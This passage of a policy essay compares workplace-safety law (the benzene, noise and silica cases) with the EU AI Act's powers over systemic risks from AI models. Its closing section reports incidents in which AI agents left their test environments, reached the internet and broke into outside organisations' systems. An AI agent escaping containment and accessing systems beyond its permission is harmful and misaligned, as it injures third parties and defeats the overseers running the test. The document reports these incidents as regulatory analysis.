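The commission took its test from the Supreme Court's benzene decision, *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (Stevens, 1980). OSHA had adopted its benzene limit of 10 parts per million from a private standard in 1971, when the established danger was blood disease, not cancer. By 1976 its research arm considered the link with leukaemia conclusive, but the evidence came mostly from people exposed to far higher concentrations.

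OSHA had very little evidence of harm below that level. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently never breathed more than 9 parts per million of benzene. Dow's researchers did not conclude that benzene had caused the deaths, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and because they found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposures.

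When OSHA proposed a benzene limit of 1 part per million, it asked the public only whether that was the lowest level industry could achieve, not whether 10 parts per million was dangerous. OSHA estimated that the new rule would require about $266 million in equipment and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers. In the refineries that produced benzene, the initial cost was $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

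The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people call driving a car unsafe. He gave two examples to show what he meant by a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene will be fatal. Stevens left OSHA to decide where between these odds a risk becomes significant. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, although OSHRC later relied on it.

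OSHA might have met this standard with the industry's figures. An industry witness had testified that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or 1 in 2,000 workers, only half the risk in Stevens's second example. Stevens considered the possibility that OSHA thought two lives every six years worth saving, but OSHA had not made that finding. It had said it must choose the most protective limit because no level was safe. The Court expressly declined to decide what findings the evidence could have supported.

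The law review note *Safety Law-Occupational Safety and Health-The Benzene Case* records that Stevens remarked at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." OSHA similarly argued that it would be helpless until workers died. Stevens answered that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make assumptions that err towards too much protection, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them.

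### How long employers could rely on a noise code

British judges have considered when an employer must stop relying on an official limit. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code recommending that nobody work eight hours a day in steady noise above 90 decibels. The code stated that this limit would not protect everybody, because some people's hearing is more easily damaged. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (UK Supreme Court, 2011) describes the case of Mrs Baker, who started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15, and worked for 18 years in noise of about 85 or 86 decibels, below the code's limit. She suffered a slight loss of hearing, which the trial judge valued at £5,000.

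English negligence law lets an employer follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad. The employer must also keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge, and may have to do more if it knows more than most employers. Lawyers for the two sides could cite several documents on hearing loss from noise below 90 decibels. A British Standard of 1976 contained tables for estimating how many people would lose hearing at those levels. In 1982 the European Commission proposed requiring protection at 85 decibels and above, but withdrew the proposal two years later. A weaker directive followed in 1986, the British government consulted on it in 1987, and new regulations took effect on 1 January 1990.

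Judges reached very different conclusions from these documents about when employers became liable. The trial judge allowed average employers to rely on the code until the consultation and then gave them about two years to act, so they were not liable before 1990. The Court of Appeal found Mrs Baker's employer liable from January 1978 under the Factories Act, which required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's dates by three votes to two. The dissenters, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, thought that material available by 1976 should have alerted employers and that ear protectors were not inordinately expensive.

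The lawyers agreed that scientific knowledge of the risk had barely changed in this period. Officials and employers had known about the risk since at least 1972 and had stopped accepting it by the late 1980s, so the change was mostly in how much risk they tolerated. An official committee recommended in 1975 that the government reconsider the limit at regular intervals, but the government's draft regulations of 1981 still used 90 decibels.

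The majority did not treat following a code as a complete defence. Lord Dyson wrote that employers might lose its protection if lobbying had weakened the code, if everyone in the field had become fatalistic about the danger, or if the code had fallen behind the science. He also accepted that the Factories Act covered noise, although Parliament had clearly not been thinking of noise when it passed the Act. The decision concerned compensation for past harm, so it would not have stopped the government from imposing a lower limit in future.

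Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, two larger companies, fared worse than Mrs Baker's employer because they had looked into the risks below 90 decibels and by early 1983 had concluded that some action was desirable. The trial judge held that they would have been liable from 1985, five years before their less attentive competitors. Lord Mance, who wrote the main judgment, objected that this blamed them "for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". Lord Dyson, who was also in the majority, disagreed, so Lord Mance lacked enough support on this point and the earlier date stood. The American court in the tank case had similarly held that an employer who knows a standard is inadequate must do more than obey it.

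### One hazard under four thresholds

Suppose that stored battery packs slowly leak a vapour, and two laboratories find that it causes cancer in rats and mice. Toxicologists estimate a 30 per cent chance that it also causes cancer in people at the concentrations found in warehouses. If it does, 5 in every 1,000 people who work in such a warehouse for 40 years will die of the cancer. One warehouse employs 100 people. Fans to remove the vapour would cost $1.2 million over the 40 years, and the regulator values preventing one death at $10 million. All these facts and figures are invented.

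The laboratories published their studies three months ago, but no battery maker has issued a warning and the distributor has not heard of the studies. The hazard is therefore not yet recognised, and it would not be even if the toxicologists were certain. An internal memo about the studies could make it a recognised hazard for this distributor alone.

*Significant risk.* A risk of 5 in 1,000 is five times the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. But he also wrote that OSHA must show that a significant risk is more likely than not, and a 30 per cent chance does not meet that test. OSHA could reply that a 30 per cent chance of a risk of 5 in 1,000 equals a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, which is still above his example. Stevens did not explain which calculation to use. In rulemaking, OSHA's freedom to make cautious assumptions might be enough. In an enforcement case,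 the fate of Scribner's estimate suggests that OSHA would lose.

The NRC compares costs and benefits before it requires most changes at an approved reactor. If the regulator did the same here, it would expect the vapour to kill 100 × 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.15 people over the 40 years. Preventing that is worth $1.5 million, so the fans pass. In a warehouse with 50 workers, the fans would be worth only $750,000 and would fail, although each worker there faces the same danger. The result of a cost-benefit test depends on how many people a control protects, unlike the significant risk test, which is based on the danger to each person.

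Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require measures against a systemic risk when there is *serious and substantiated concern*. The vapour would probably meet this standard, because cancer is serious and two independent studies substantiate the concern, even if they are not conclusive.

| Threshold | Result on these facts | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised hazard | Not met | Battery makers issue a warning, or the distributor's managers discuss the studies |
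| Significant risk | Probably not met | New studies raise the 30 per cent above 50 |
| Justified cost | Met | The warehouse employs fewer than 80 people |
| Serious and substantiated concern | Probably met | Other laboratories cannot repeat the animal results |

### Who should have to prove it

Moving the burden of proof to the firm changes less than one might expect. If the distributor had to prove that the vapour was more likely than not harmless, it would win, because there is a 70 per cent chance that the vapour is harmless. The burden matters when the evidence is evenly balanced or, more often, when there isn't any. If nobody had tested the vapour, the warehouse could carry on if the regulator bore the burden, but the distributor would have to pay for tests or remove the vapour if it bore the burden itself. In the benzene case, OSHA wanted to raise the standard of proof as well as shift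 the burden. As Stevens described it, industry would have had to prove a safe level "apparently beyond a shadow of a doubt".

The usual reason for placing the burden of proof on the regulator is that whoever proposes a rule should justify it. Stevens added that workplaces contain thousands of proven or suspected carcinogens, and that presuming each one dangerous at any level could cost industry enormous sums for little benefit. Proving a substance harmless is also very hard, since no study can rule out a very small effect. Congress had required companies to prove safety in some laws on toxic substances. The workplace statute had no such requirement, so Stevens inferred that OSHA bore the normal burden.

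The case for placing the burden of proof on the firm is strongest when harm takes a long time to appear. Industry began using vinyl chloride in 1939, but scientists did not identify it as a carcinogen until the early 1970s. If a regulator had to wait for proof from human illness, a generation of workers would be exposed before it could act. The firm also chose the substance and profits from it, and is usually better able than its workers to pay for tests.

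The firm's argument is weaker when it alone holds the evidence. Any laboratory can test MOCA on rats, but only the companies could routinely measure how much their own workers were absorbing. The commission counted the missing urine tests against OSHA, which was defensible because OSHA's inspectors had been inside both plants and had taken samples. Counting missing tests against a regulator would be much less fair if the regulator could not run them. The developer of a frontier model may be the only party able to test it before release, and if it does not run a test, outsiders may not know that there was anything to find.

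Tests based on what a firm knew can discourage firms from investigating hazards. A firm that investigates may create the memo that proves recognition, or become liable five years before its competitors, as Courtaulds and Pretty Polly did. Ball and Ramakrishnan have the same worry about AI laws that apply only once a developer finds a dangerous ability. OSHRC removes part of the penalty for being careful by refusing to treat precautions as proof of a hazard, but a firm that writes down its fears still takes a legal risk.

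A better arrangement is to make the firm collect the evidence and leave the regulator to prove its case with it. Stevens suggested a version of this for benzene. If OSHA set the limit at 5 parts per million, it could still require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less. The results would show whether OSHA's assumptions were right and could justify a lower limit later. A Department of Justice brief describes a similar case in cottonseed mills. Experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect, but in 1985 the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower exposure limits. The experts unanimously recommended medical checks, partly to protect the most susceptible workers and partly to find out how large the risk was.

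Firms may measure badly or choose convenient samples, so the regulator has to be able to check their work. It also needs a remedy if a firm doesn't do the tests, such as presuming that the hazard exists until the firm produces the results. This would give firms a reason to test without requiring anyone to prove that a substance is perfectly safe. For MOCA, the measurement was a urine test that a few of Conap's workers had already taken. Regular tests of everyone who handled the chemical at both plants would have given Scribner far better figures than one day's samples.

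## What waiting costs and what mistaken controls cost

While a regulator gathers evidence about a chemical such as MOCA, people go on working with it. If the regulator acts sooner, firms may pay for controls that protect nobody. Supporters of the general duty tend to worry more about delay, while employers who want a rule first tend to worry more about needless controls. Researchers have tried to measure both kinds of loss and have had more success with delay.

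### Why workplace rules take so long

GAO found that OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue 58 significant standards. OSHA typically spent more than half of that time deciding what to propose, and another 39 months moving from the proposal to a final rule. GAO counted from OSHA's first announcement that it was working on a standard, so the time since somebody noticed the hazard is longer. The rule on confined spaces, which came too late for the men in the General Dynamics tanks, took seventeen and a half years. The rule on scaffolds took nineteen. In Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, a GAO official said she could not work out why, because nobody had documented the reasons.

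Much of the work is showing, industry by industry, that firms can install and afford the controls. OSHA learns this mostly by visiting workplaces, which usually requires the employer's permission. A survey takes at least a year to prepare and get approved by the White House. Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Priorities also change with each new head of the agency. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, on a rule about strains and repetitive injuries, which delayed other standards. Congress then cancelled the finished rule.

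OSHA worked faster when Congress or a court set a deadline. The nine standards with deadlines, out of 58, took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. But Congress also waived some of the procedure for at least three of the nine, and OSHA had begun work on at least one before its deadline was set, so deadlines probably don't explain the whole difference. According to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012), OSHA takes about 50 per cent longer than EPA to adopt rules, and at least twice as long as the Department of Transportation.

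GAO's figures stop in 2010, but OSHA does not seem to have become faster. In September 2011 it received a petition for an emergency rule on heat. It proposed an ordinary rule in August 2024, according to DLA Piper (2026). A 2026 list of pending rules from J. J. Keller, a compliance firm, still shows that rule at the proposal stage. ISHN reports that Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, thinks a final heat standard is highly unlikely under the present administration. OSHA also hopes to replace its 1980 fire brigade standard in April 2027, according to AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026).

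The time spent on rulemaking allows for public participation. Barab told Congress that OSHA gives the public more say in its rules than any other agency does. Written comment periods can last months, hearings on large standards can last weeks, and anyone may testify.

### Forty-two years for one number

Workers who cut stone, brick or concrete breathe in silica dust, which scars the lungs and can cause lung cancer. OSHA adopted a limit in 1971. In 1974 NIOSH, the government's workplace health research institute, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*.

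OSHA began the silica rulemaking in 1997, when it put silica on its agenda. *Status of Regulatory Efforts*, an online timeline of the rule, lists a working group in 1998, meetings with interested parties in 1999 and 2000, and a small-business panel in December 2003. OSHA sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2011 and did not publish the proposal until September 2013. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had complained in *Comments of the American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations* (2009) that such reviews had cost workers' lives. OSHA issued the final rule in March 2016. Employers and unions both sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in December 2017.

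OSHA projected that its silica rule would prevent 642 deaths a year and cost employers just over $1 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace*. If OSHA had taken only its average time to issue a rule, this one would have come out around the start of 2005, eleven years earlier than it did. At the projected rates, those eleven years account for about 7,000 preventable deaths and about $11 billion in savings for employers, or roughly $1.6 million per death.

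This sum is crude. The 642 figure is a forecast, and because silica diseases take decades to develop, the deaths would be spread over many later years. Silica is also an easy case in hindsight. The government's own scientists had recommended the lower limit in 1974, so the hazard was already known during the long delay. The case is therefore less useful for judging how long to wait when the evidence is thin.

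### The record of emergency rules

Congress meant the emergency power to spare workers this kind of wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) lists all eleven emergency standards that OSHA has issued. Nobody challenged three of them, and OSHA withdrew a fourth, on COVID-19 in health care, before a court ruled. Courts ruled on the other seven and left only one fully intact, on the chemical acrylonitrile. They blocked or struck down five, most recently the 2021 rule on vaccination and testing, and removed two of the fourteen carcinogens covered by the seventh.

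In 1983 OSHA issued an emergency rule lowering the asbestos exposure limit, and estimated that six months under it would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The Fifth Circuit found this projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger within six months. It also thought the rule unnecessary, partly because OSHA could enforce the existing limit more strictly and was on course to finish a permanent standard within a year. OSHA issued the permanent standard in June 1986, more than two and a half years after the emergency rule.

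Waiting does less harm when firms reduce a hazard on their own. In 2006 two unions petitioned OSHA about diacetyl, a butter flavouring linked to severe lung disease in workers at microwave popcorn factories. OSHA did not issue an emergency rule. Its officials later told GAO that they could probably have proved a grave danger. But manufacturers had quickly improved their ventilation and used less diacetyl, which made it harder to show that an emergency rule was necessary. OSHA could not have known beforehand that they would do so.

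The statute also expects OSHA to replace an emergency rule with a permanent one within six months. OSHA replaced five of its early emergency rules within a year, all before 1980. It withdrew most of the health care rule in December 2021 because the six months had run out before the permanent version was ready. The agency that regulates mines has fared much better, issuing five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012 without a court challenge. It deals with a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year, and faces a less demanding standard of judicial review.

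### Who gains from delay

Firms sometimes want a regulator to act quickly. Shapiro and McGarity, in *Reorienting OSHA* (1989), compare OSHA with the FDA. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has good reason to hand over its data quickly. An employer facing a new OSHA standard saves money while the standard is delayed, so it has little reason to help OSHA collect evidence. Once a drug is approved, its manufacturer also gains from delay.

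Legislators often soften opposition to a new rule by applying it only to new plants. They have decent reasons, since changing a drawing is cheaper than changing a finished building, and the building's owner relied on the old rules. But the exemption also makes old plants more valuable. Suppose the battery distributor's old warehouse costs $200,000 a year more to run than a new one would, including the loan to build it, so the distributor plans to replace it. If the city then requires a fire system costing $300,000 a year in new warehouses only, the distributor saves $100,000 a year by staying put. The warehouse with the unsuitable sprinklers stays open, and the rule has made its workers less safe than they would have been without it.

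American air pollution law created the same incentive. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has set federal limits for new power plants and left most existing ones to the states. Congress later required an old plant to meet modern requirements if its owner made a major change that increased pollution. That gave owners a reason to call their work routine repair, or to avoid improvements that might count as a major change. The backfit rule could have a similar effect on reactors, because it protects licensed plants from demands that new plants must meet.

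An exemption does much less harm if it has an end date. The city could give existing warehouses five years to install the fire system. The distributor could then plan for the cost and would gain little from keeping the old building open past the deadline.

### Counting false alarms

Critics of early regulation say it leads to costly controls on harmless things. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this had happened. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

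Four of the 88 cases met this test. In 28 cases the risk was judged to be real, including the heart valve damage from slimming pills that led Belgium to reconsider those drugs. In 32 the evidence had not settled whether the risk was real. Governments had never regulated 11 of the alleged hazards. In the other 13, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the regulator had traded one risk for another.

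Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised how an earlier paper sorted the same 88 cases. He argued that the researchers labelled uncertain risks as real on weak grounds, for example because nobody knew a safe level of exposure, or because a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions implied a danger. Some of their choices do look generous, such as counting the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk although most food regulators consider it safe in ordinary amounts. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

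Most of the review's cases came from a few works by critics of regulation, so it measures how often those critics were right, not how often regulators are wrong. It leaves out mistaken controls that no critic wrote about. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed hazards, but nobody had counted missed hazards in the same way. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36.

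The four cases are still useful because they show the harm and expense of a false alarm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, with six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among the vaccinated. The programme cost more than $120 million, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation.

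Officials had reason to hurry. In 1957 a flu pandemic arrived earlier than expected, Americans received only about half of the vaccine doses, and about 70,000 people died. In 1976 one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

The false alarm over saccharin was much milder. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and American products containing it had to carry a warning from 1977. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, but the saccharin warning lasted until 2000.

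The long American reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria in meat, has also been counted as a mistaken control. The mistake is less obvious because the control kept a safety measure off the market. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Regulators can therefore make people less safe by acting too early as well as too late, though better hygiene could have prevented some of the illnesses that irradiation would have.

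### Comparing the two losses

A simple formula compares the harm from waiting with the cost of a mistaken control. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected hazard is real, *H* the yearly harm a control would prevent if the hazard is real, and *D* the number of years the regulator would wait. Let *F* be the cost of installing the control and *c* the yearly cost of running it.

Expected loss from waiting = *p* × *H* × *D*

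Expected cost of acting now = (1 − *p*) × *F* + *c* × *D*

The installation cost counts as a cost of acting early only if the hazard turns out not to be real, because otherwise firms would eventually have to pay it anyway. The running cost counts in both cases, because firms that act early pay it for the extra years.

Suppose a state has 100 battery warehouses and its regulator suspects that a type of battery gives off an explosive gas in storage. If the suspicion is right, explosions will do $4 million of harm a year, including a dollar value for deaths. Gas detectors would cost $10 million to install in all the warehouses and $500,000 a year to run. These figures are invented.

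| Chance that the hazard is real | Delay | Loss from waiting | Cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 years | $2.4 million | $8 million | Wait |
| 30% | 8 years | $9.6 million | $11 million | Wait, narrowly |
| 30% | 19 years | $22.8 million | $16.5 million | Act |
| 50% | 8 years | $16 million | $9 million | Act |
| 10% | 19 years | $7.6 million | $18.5 million | Wait |

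At a 30 per cent chance, waiting and acting now cost the same if the delay lasts ten years. A regulator that can finish a rule in two years should therefore wait for it, while one that expects to take as long as OSHA took over silica should act now. At 50 per cent, the break-even delay is a little over three years. At 10 per cent, waiting costs less however long the delay, because the expected harm of $400,000 a year is less than the running cost of the controls.

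The cost of the first step matters as much as the delay. If wider gaps between pallets worked equally well, and cost $1 million to arrange and $500,000 a year in lost space, asking for them instead would pay after one year at a 30 per cent chance. A cheap measure is also easier to undo after a false alarm.

The formula assumes that the hazard is either fully real or absent. The economist Talbot Page described decisions about carcinogens this way. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found his approach useful for balancing the two errors but pointed out that real problems are rarely so clear-cut. A substance may be weakly harmful, or harmful only at high doses. The formula's total in dollars also does not show that workers bear the loss from waiting while firms bear the cost of acting.

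### When the hazard is growing

The yearly harm in the table is constant. If it instead doubled every year because the batteries were becoming more common, the total harm over eight years would be $1,020 million, not $32 million. If the cost of the detectors stayed the same, even a 2 per cent chance that the hazard is real would then justify acting now.

AI may be closer to this case, although nobody has measured how quickly its hazards grow. If OSHA had begun a rule in March 2019 and taken its average time, the rule would come out in December 2026. In March 2019, OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. Six years later, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. Developers' own standards have also changed faster than OSHA can finish a rule. Anthropic's commitment to pause training unilaterally lasted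 29 months, until February 2026, ten months less than OSHA usually needs to turn a proposal into a final rule.

Rapid change also makes early controls more likely to address the wrong hazard. An AI rule written in 2019 would probably have dealt with fake news articles. Mistaken controls on AI could also do harm by keeping a useful model from the public. But a regulator can lift a mistaken hold on a release the following week, whereas it cannot recall published weights.

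## New risks under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply in August 2025. Its drafters expected models to change faster than legislators could amend the Act. They therefore gave developers of the most capable models a broad duty to manage systemic risk, and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers to act on dangers that nobody had listed. This resembles a general duty combined with a power to reopen an approval, except that developers need no approval to release a model.

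### From a suspicion to a recall

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and customers that use the model.

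The definition names no particular hazard. Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the Act, gives examples such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. It introduces them with "include, but are not limited to", as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

Suppose hundreds of European electricity traders use agents built on the same model. Researchers notice that on cold evenings the agents tend to hold back power at the same moment without being told to, and that prices jump when they do. No list of risks mentions this behaviour, but it could still be a systemic risk, since it is a foreseeable harm to society that spreads through every trader using the model. The developer's best reply would be that much simpler trading programs can do the same, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

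The scientific panel can start the process. It consists of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Under *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, but the panel does not have to show that the developer broke a rule or that anyone has been harmed. This is a much lighter burden than OSHA had in the MOCA dispute. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one.

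The Commission usually asks the developer questions next. Article 91 lets it request the documents the developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. It can fine a developer for false or misleading answers. In the electricity example, it might ask whether the developer had tested many copies of the model in one market.

If the developer's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, either to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It need not suspect a breach to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The AI Office can therefore run tests the developer did not, whereas an American regulator trying to prove a recognised hazard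 often has to rely on the firm's own measurements.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties on matters such as documentation and copyright, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for mitigation if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. These requests are effectively binding, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

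The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a serious concern, but it can request a recall whenever one is "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to all three measures. Read literally, the Act requires less evidence for taking a model off the market than for requesting a mitigation such as a filter. EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so they would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall.

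According to the Commission's FAQ *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". If a developer offers during formal talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. The July 2026 amendments let the AI Office reopen similar settlements about AI systems (the products built on models) if the facts change materially, but Article 93 has no such provision for models. A developer that had settled over the trading agents might therefore resist a second demand a year later, though the Commission could presumably begin again with a new evaluation.

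### Which models the rules cover

These powers matter most for models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but must substantiate this.

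The Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold, using criteria that include its capabilities and number of users. This would let it cover a small reasoning model like o1-mini, which the threshold alone misses. It can also cover agents, even though the Act has no separate category for them, because a Commission FAQ says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Here the developer has to produce the new facts, whereas the regulator had to in the disputes over slimming pills and bees.

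The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power the legislators have given it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law published in the Official Journal in July, gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. OSHA usually takes far longer to issue a standard. The Commission can also add thresholds based on something other than computation and update the criteria for designation.

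However, the Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. If developers' training runs grow tenfold and the Commission raises the threshold to match, models just above the old figure would lose their presumed status despite being as capable as before. The Commission could designate the dangerous ones individually, but only after identifying them.

General-purpose models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 are exempt from the Act until 2 August 2027, according to the same European Commission FAQ. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is therefore exempt for now despite Anthropic's worries about biological weapons, while a model with the same abilities released that September is covered. Developers will probably have retired many of these models by 2027, so the delay may matter most for models whose weights people have already downloaded.

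The Commission can't use delegated acts to change the definition of systemic risk or add to the Act's list of banned practices. When apps that make fake nude pictures of real people spread, the legislators had to amend the Act themselves. They adopted the ban on 8 July 2026 and it took effect on 2 December. According to the amendment's recitals, they added the ban because such systems had come into widespread use since the original Act. They could act fairly quickly partly because they were already revising the Act to simplify it.

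### A system that complies and is still dangerous

The Act most directly addresses the battery distributor's defence, that it obeyed every rule, in the part on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that control a machine's safety. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*, a national authority that finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest must require the company responsible to remove the risk by a deadline. The company must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, and the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

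Article 82 of the AI Act comes from EU product law. The 2001 directive on general product safety let authorities restrict a product that met the relevant standards if evidence showed it was dangerous. In 2008 the EU adopted model clauses for later product laws, including one for compliant products that present a risk. Article 82 follows that clause closely and adds risks to fundamental rights. A European authority can therefore accept that a company followed the rules and still demand more, without reinterpreting any rule.

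Article 82 will cover few AI systems for some time. It formally applies from August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the duties on those systems. Both now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

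Systems already on sale when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that has sold even one copy of a system before the duties start can keep selling copies of the same design under the exemption. Like the exemption for old American power plants, this gives companies a reason not to improve an old product. Article 82 does not seem to apply to systems while they are exempt either.

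The July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over these systems, which should include Article 82 for any that count as high-risk. It can inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties. There is no equivalent of Article 82 for the models themselves, but one is hardly necessary because the Commission can ask for mitigation of a systemic risk under Article 93 without finding a breach.

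### What developers promise in the Code of Practice

In a few lines, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but most relevant developers have signed, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

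The chapter's introduction tells signatories to interpret it purposively, in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, because AI develops so quickly. Under this reading, the developer in the electricity example would have to consider how large numbers of copies of its model behave together, even though the Code refers to evaluating a model and that model behaves well when tested alone.

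Each signatory writes a safety framework describing how it will assess and reduce severe risks. Under Measure 1.3 it must review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The Code gives three examples:

1. The developer is about to change how it builds models in a way that could make the risks unacceptable.
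2. A serious incident or a near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, suggests that the risks are already unacceptable.
3. The risks have changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new abilities.

Under the second example, one developer's accident can oblige its competitors to review their frameworks. Most American meat plants looked at new evidence only after FSIS ordered them to, while signatories of the Code have promised to look without an order. Signatories must also record how and why they changed a framework and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A company that drops a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause, would have to explain the change to a regulator.

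Measure 2.1 covers risks that the Code does not name. Every signatory must consider four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks that could be systemic, using what it knows about its own and similar models, incident reports, and information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It then analyses these and decides which are systemic. If the panel published a warning about trading agents, developers could not reasonably leave them off the list, but they could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

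So the developer makes the first judgement, as firms do under the older rules on reassessment. The difference is that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the Code itself states. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* confirms that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. It also simplified the procedure by removing the Commission's power to approve a code by formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and developers may rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance.

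This leaves the Commission free to ask for more when a new hazard appears, while a developer that followed the Code in good faith has a good argument against a large fine. The developer's position will be stronger if European standards bodies write harmonised standards for these duties, because meeting such a standard does create a presumption of conformity. The presumption extends only to the duties the standard covers, so lawyers could then argue over whether it covers a new hazard, much as they could over whether a sprinkler rule covers batteries.

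### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In both cases, agents that were supposed to stay inside a test had reached the internet and broken into outside systems. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had briefed them before going public, and that the officials were considering a more formal follow-up. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

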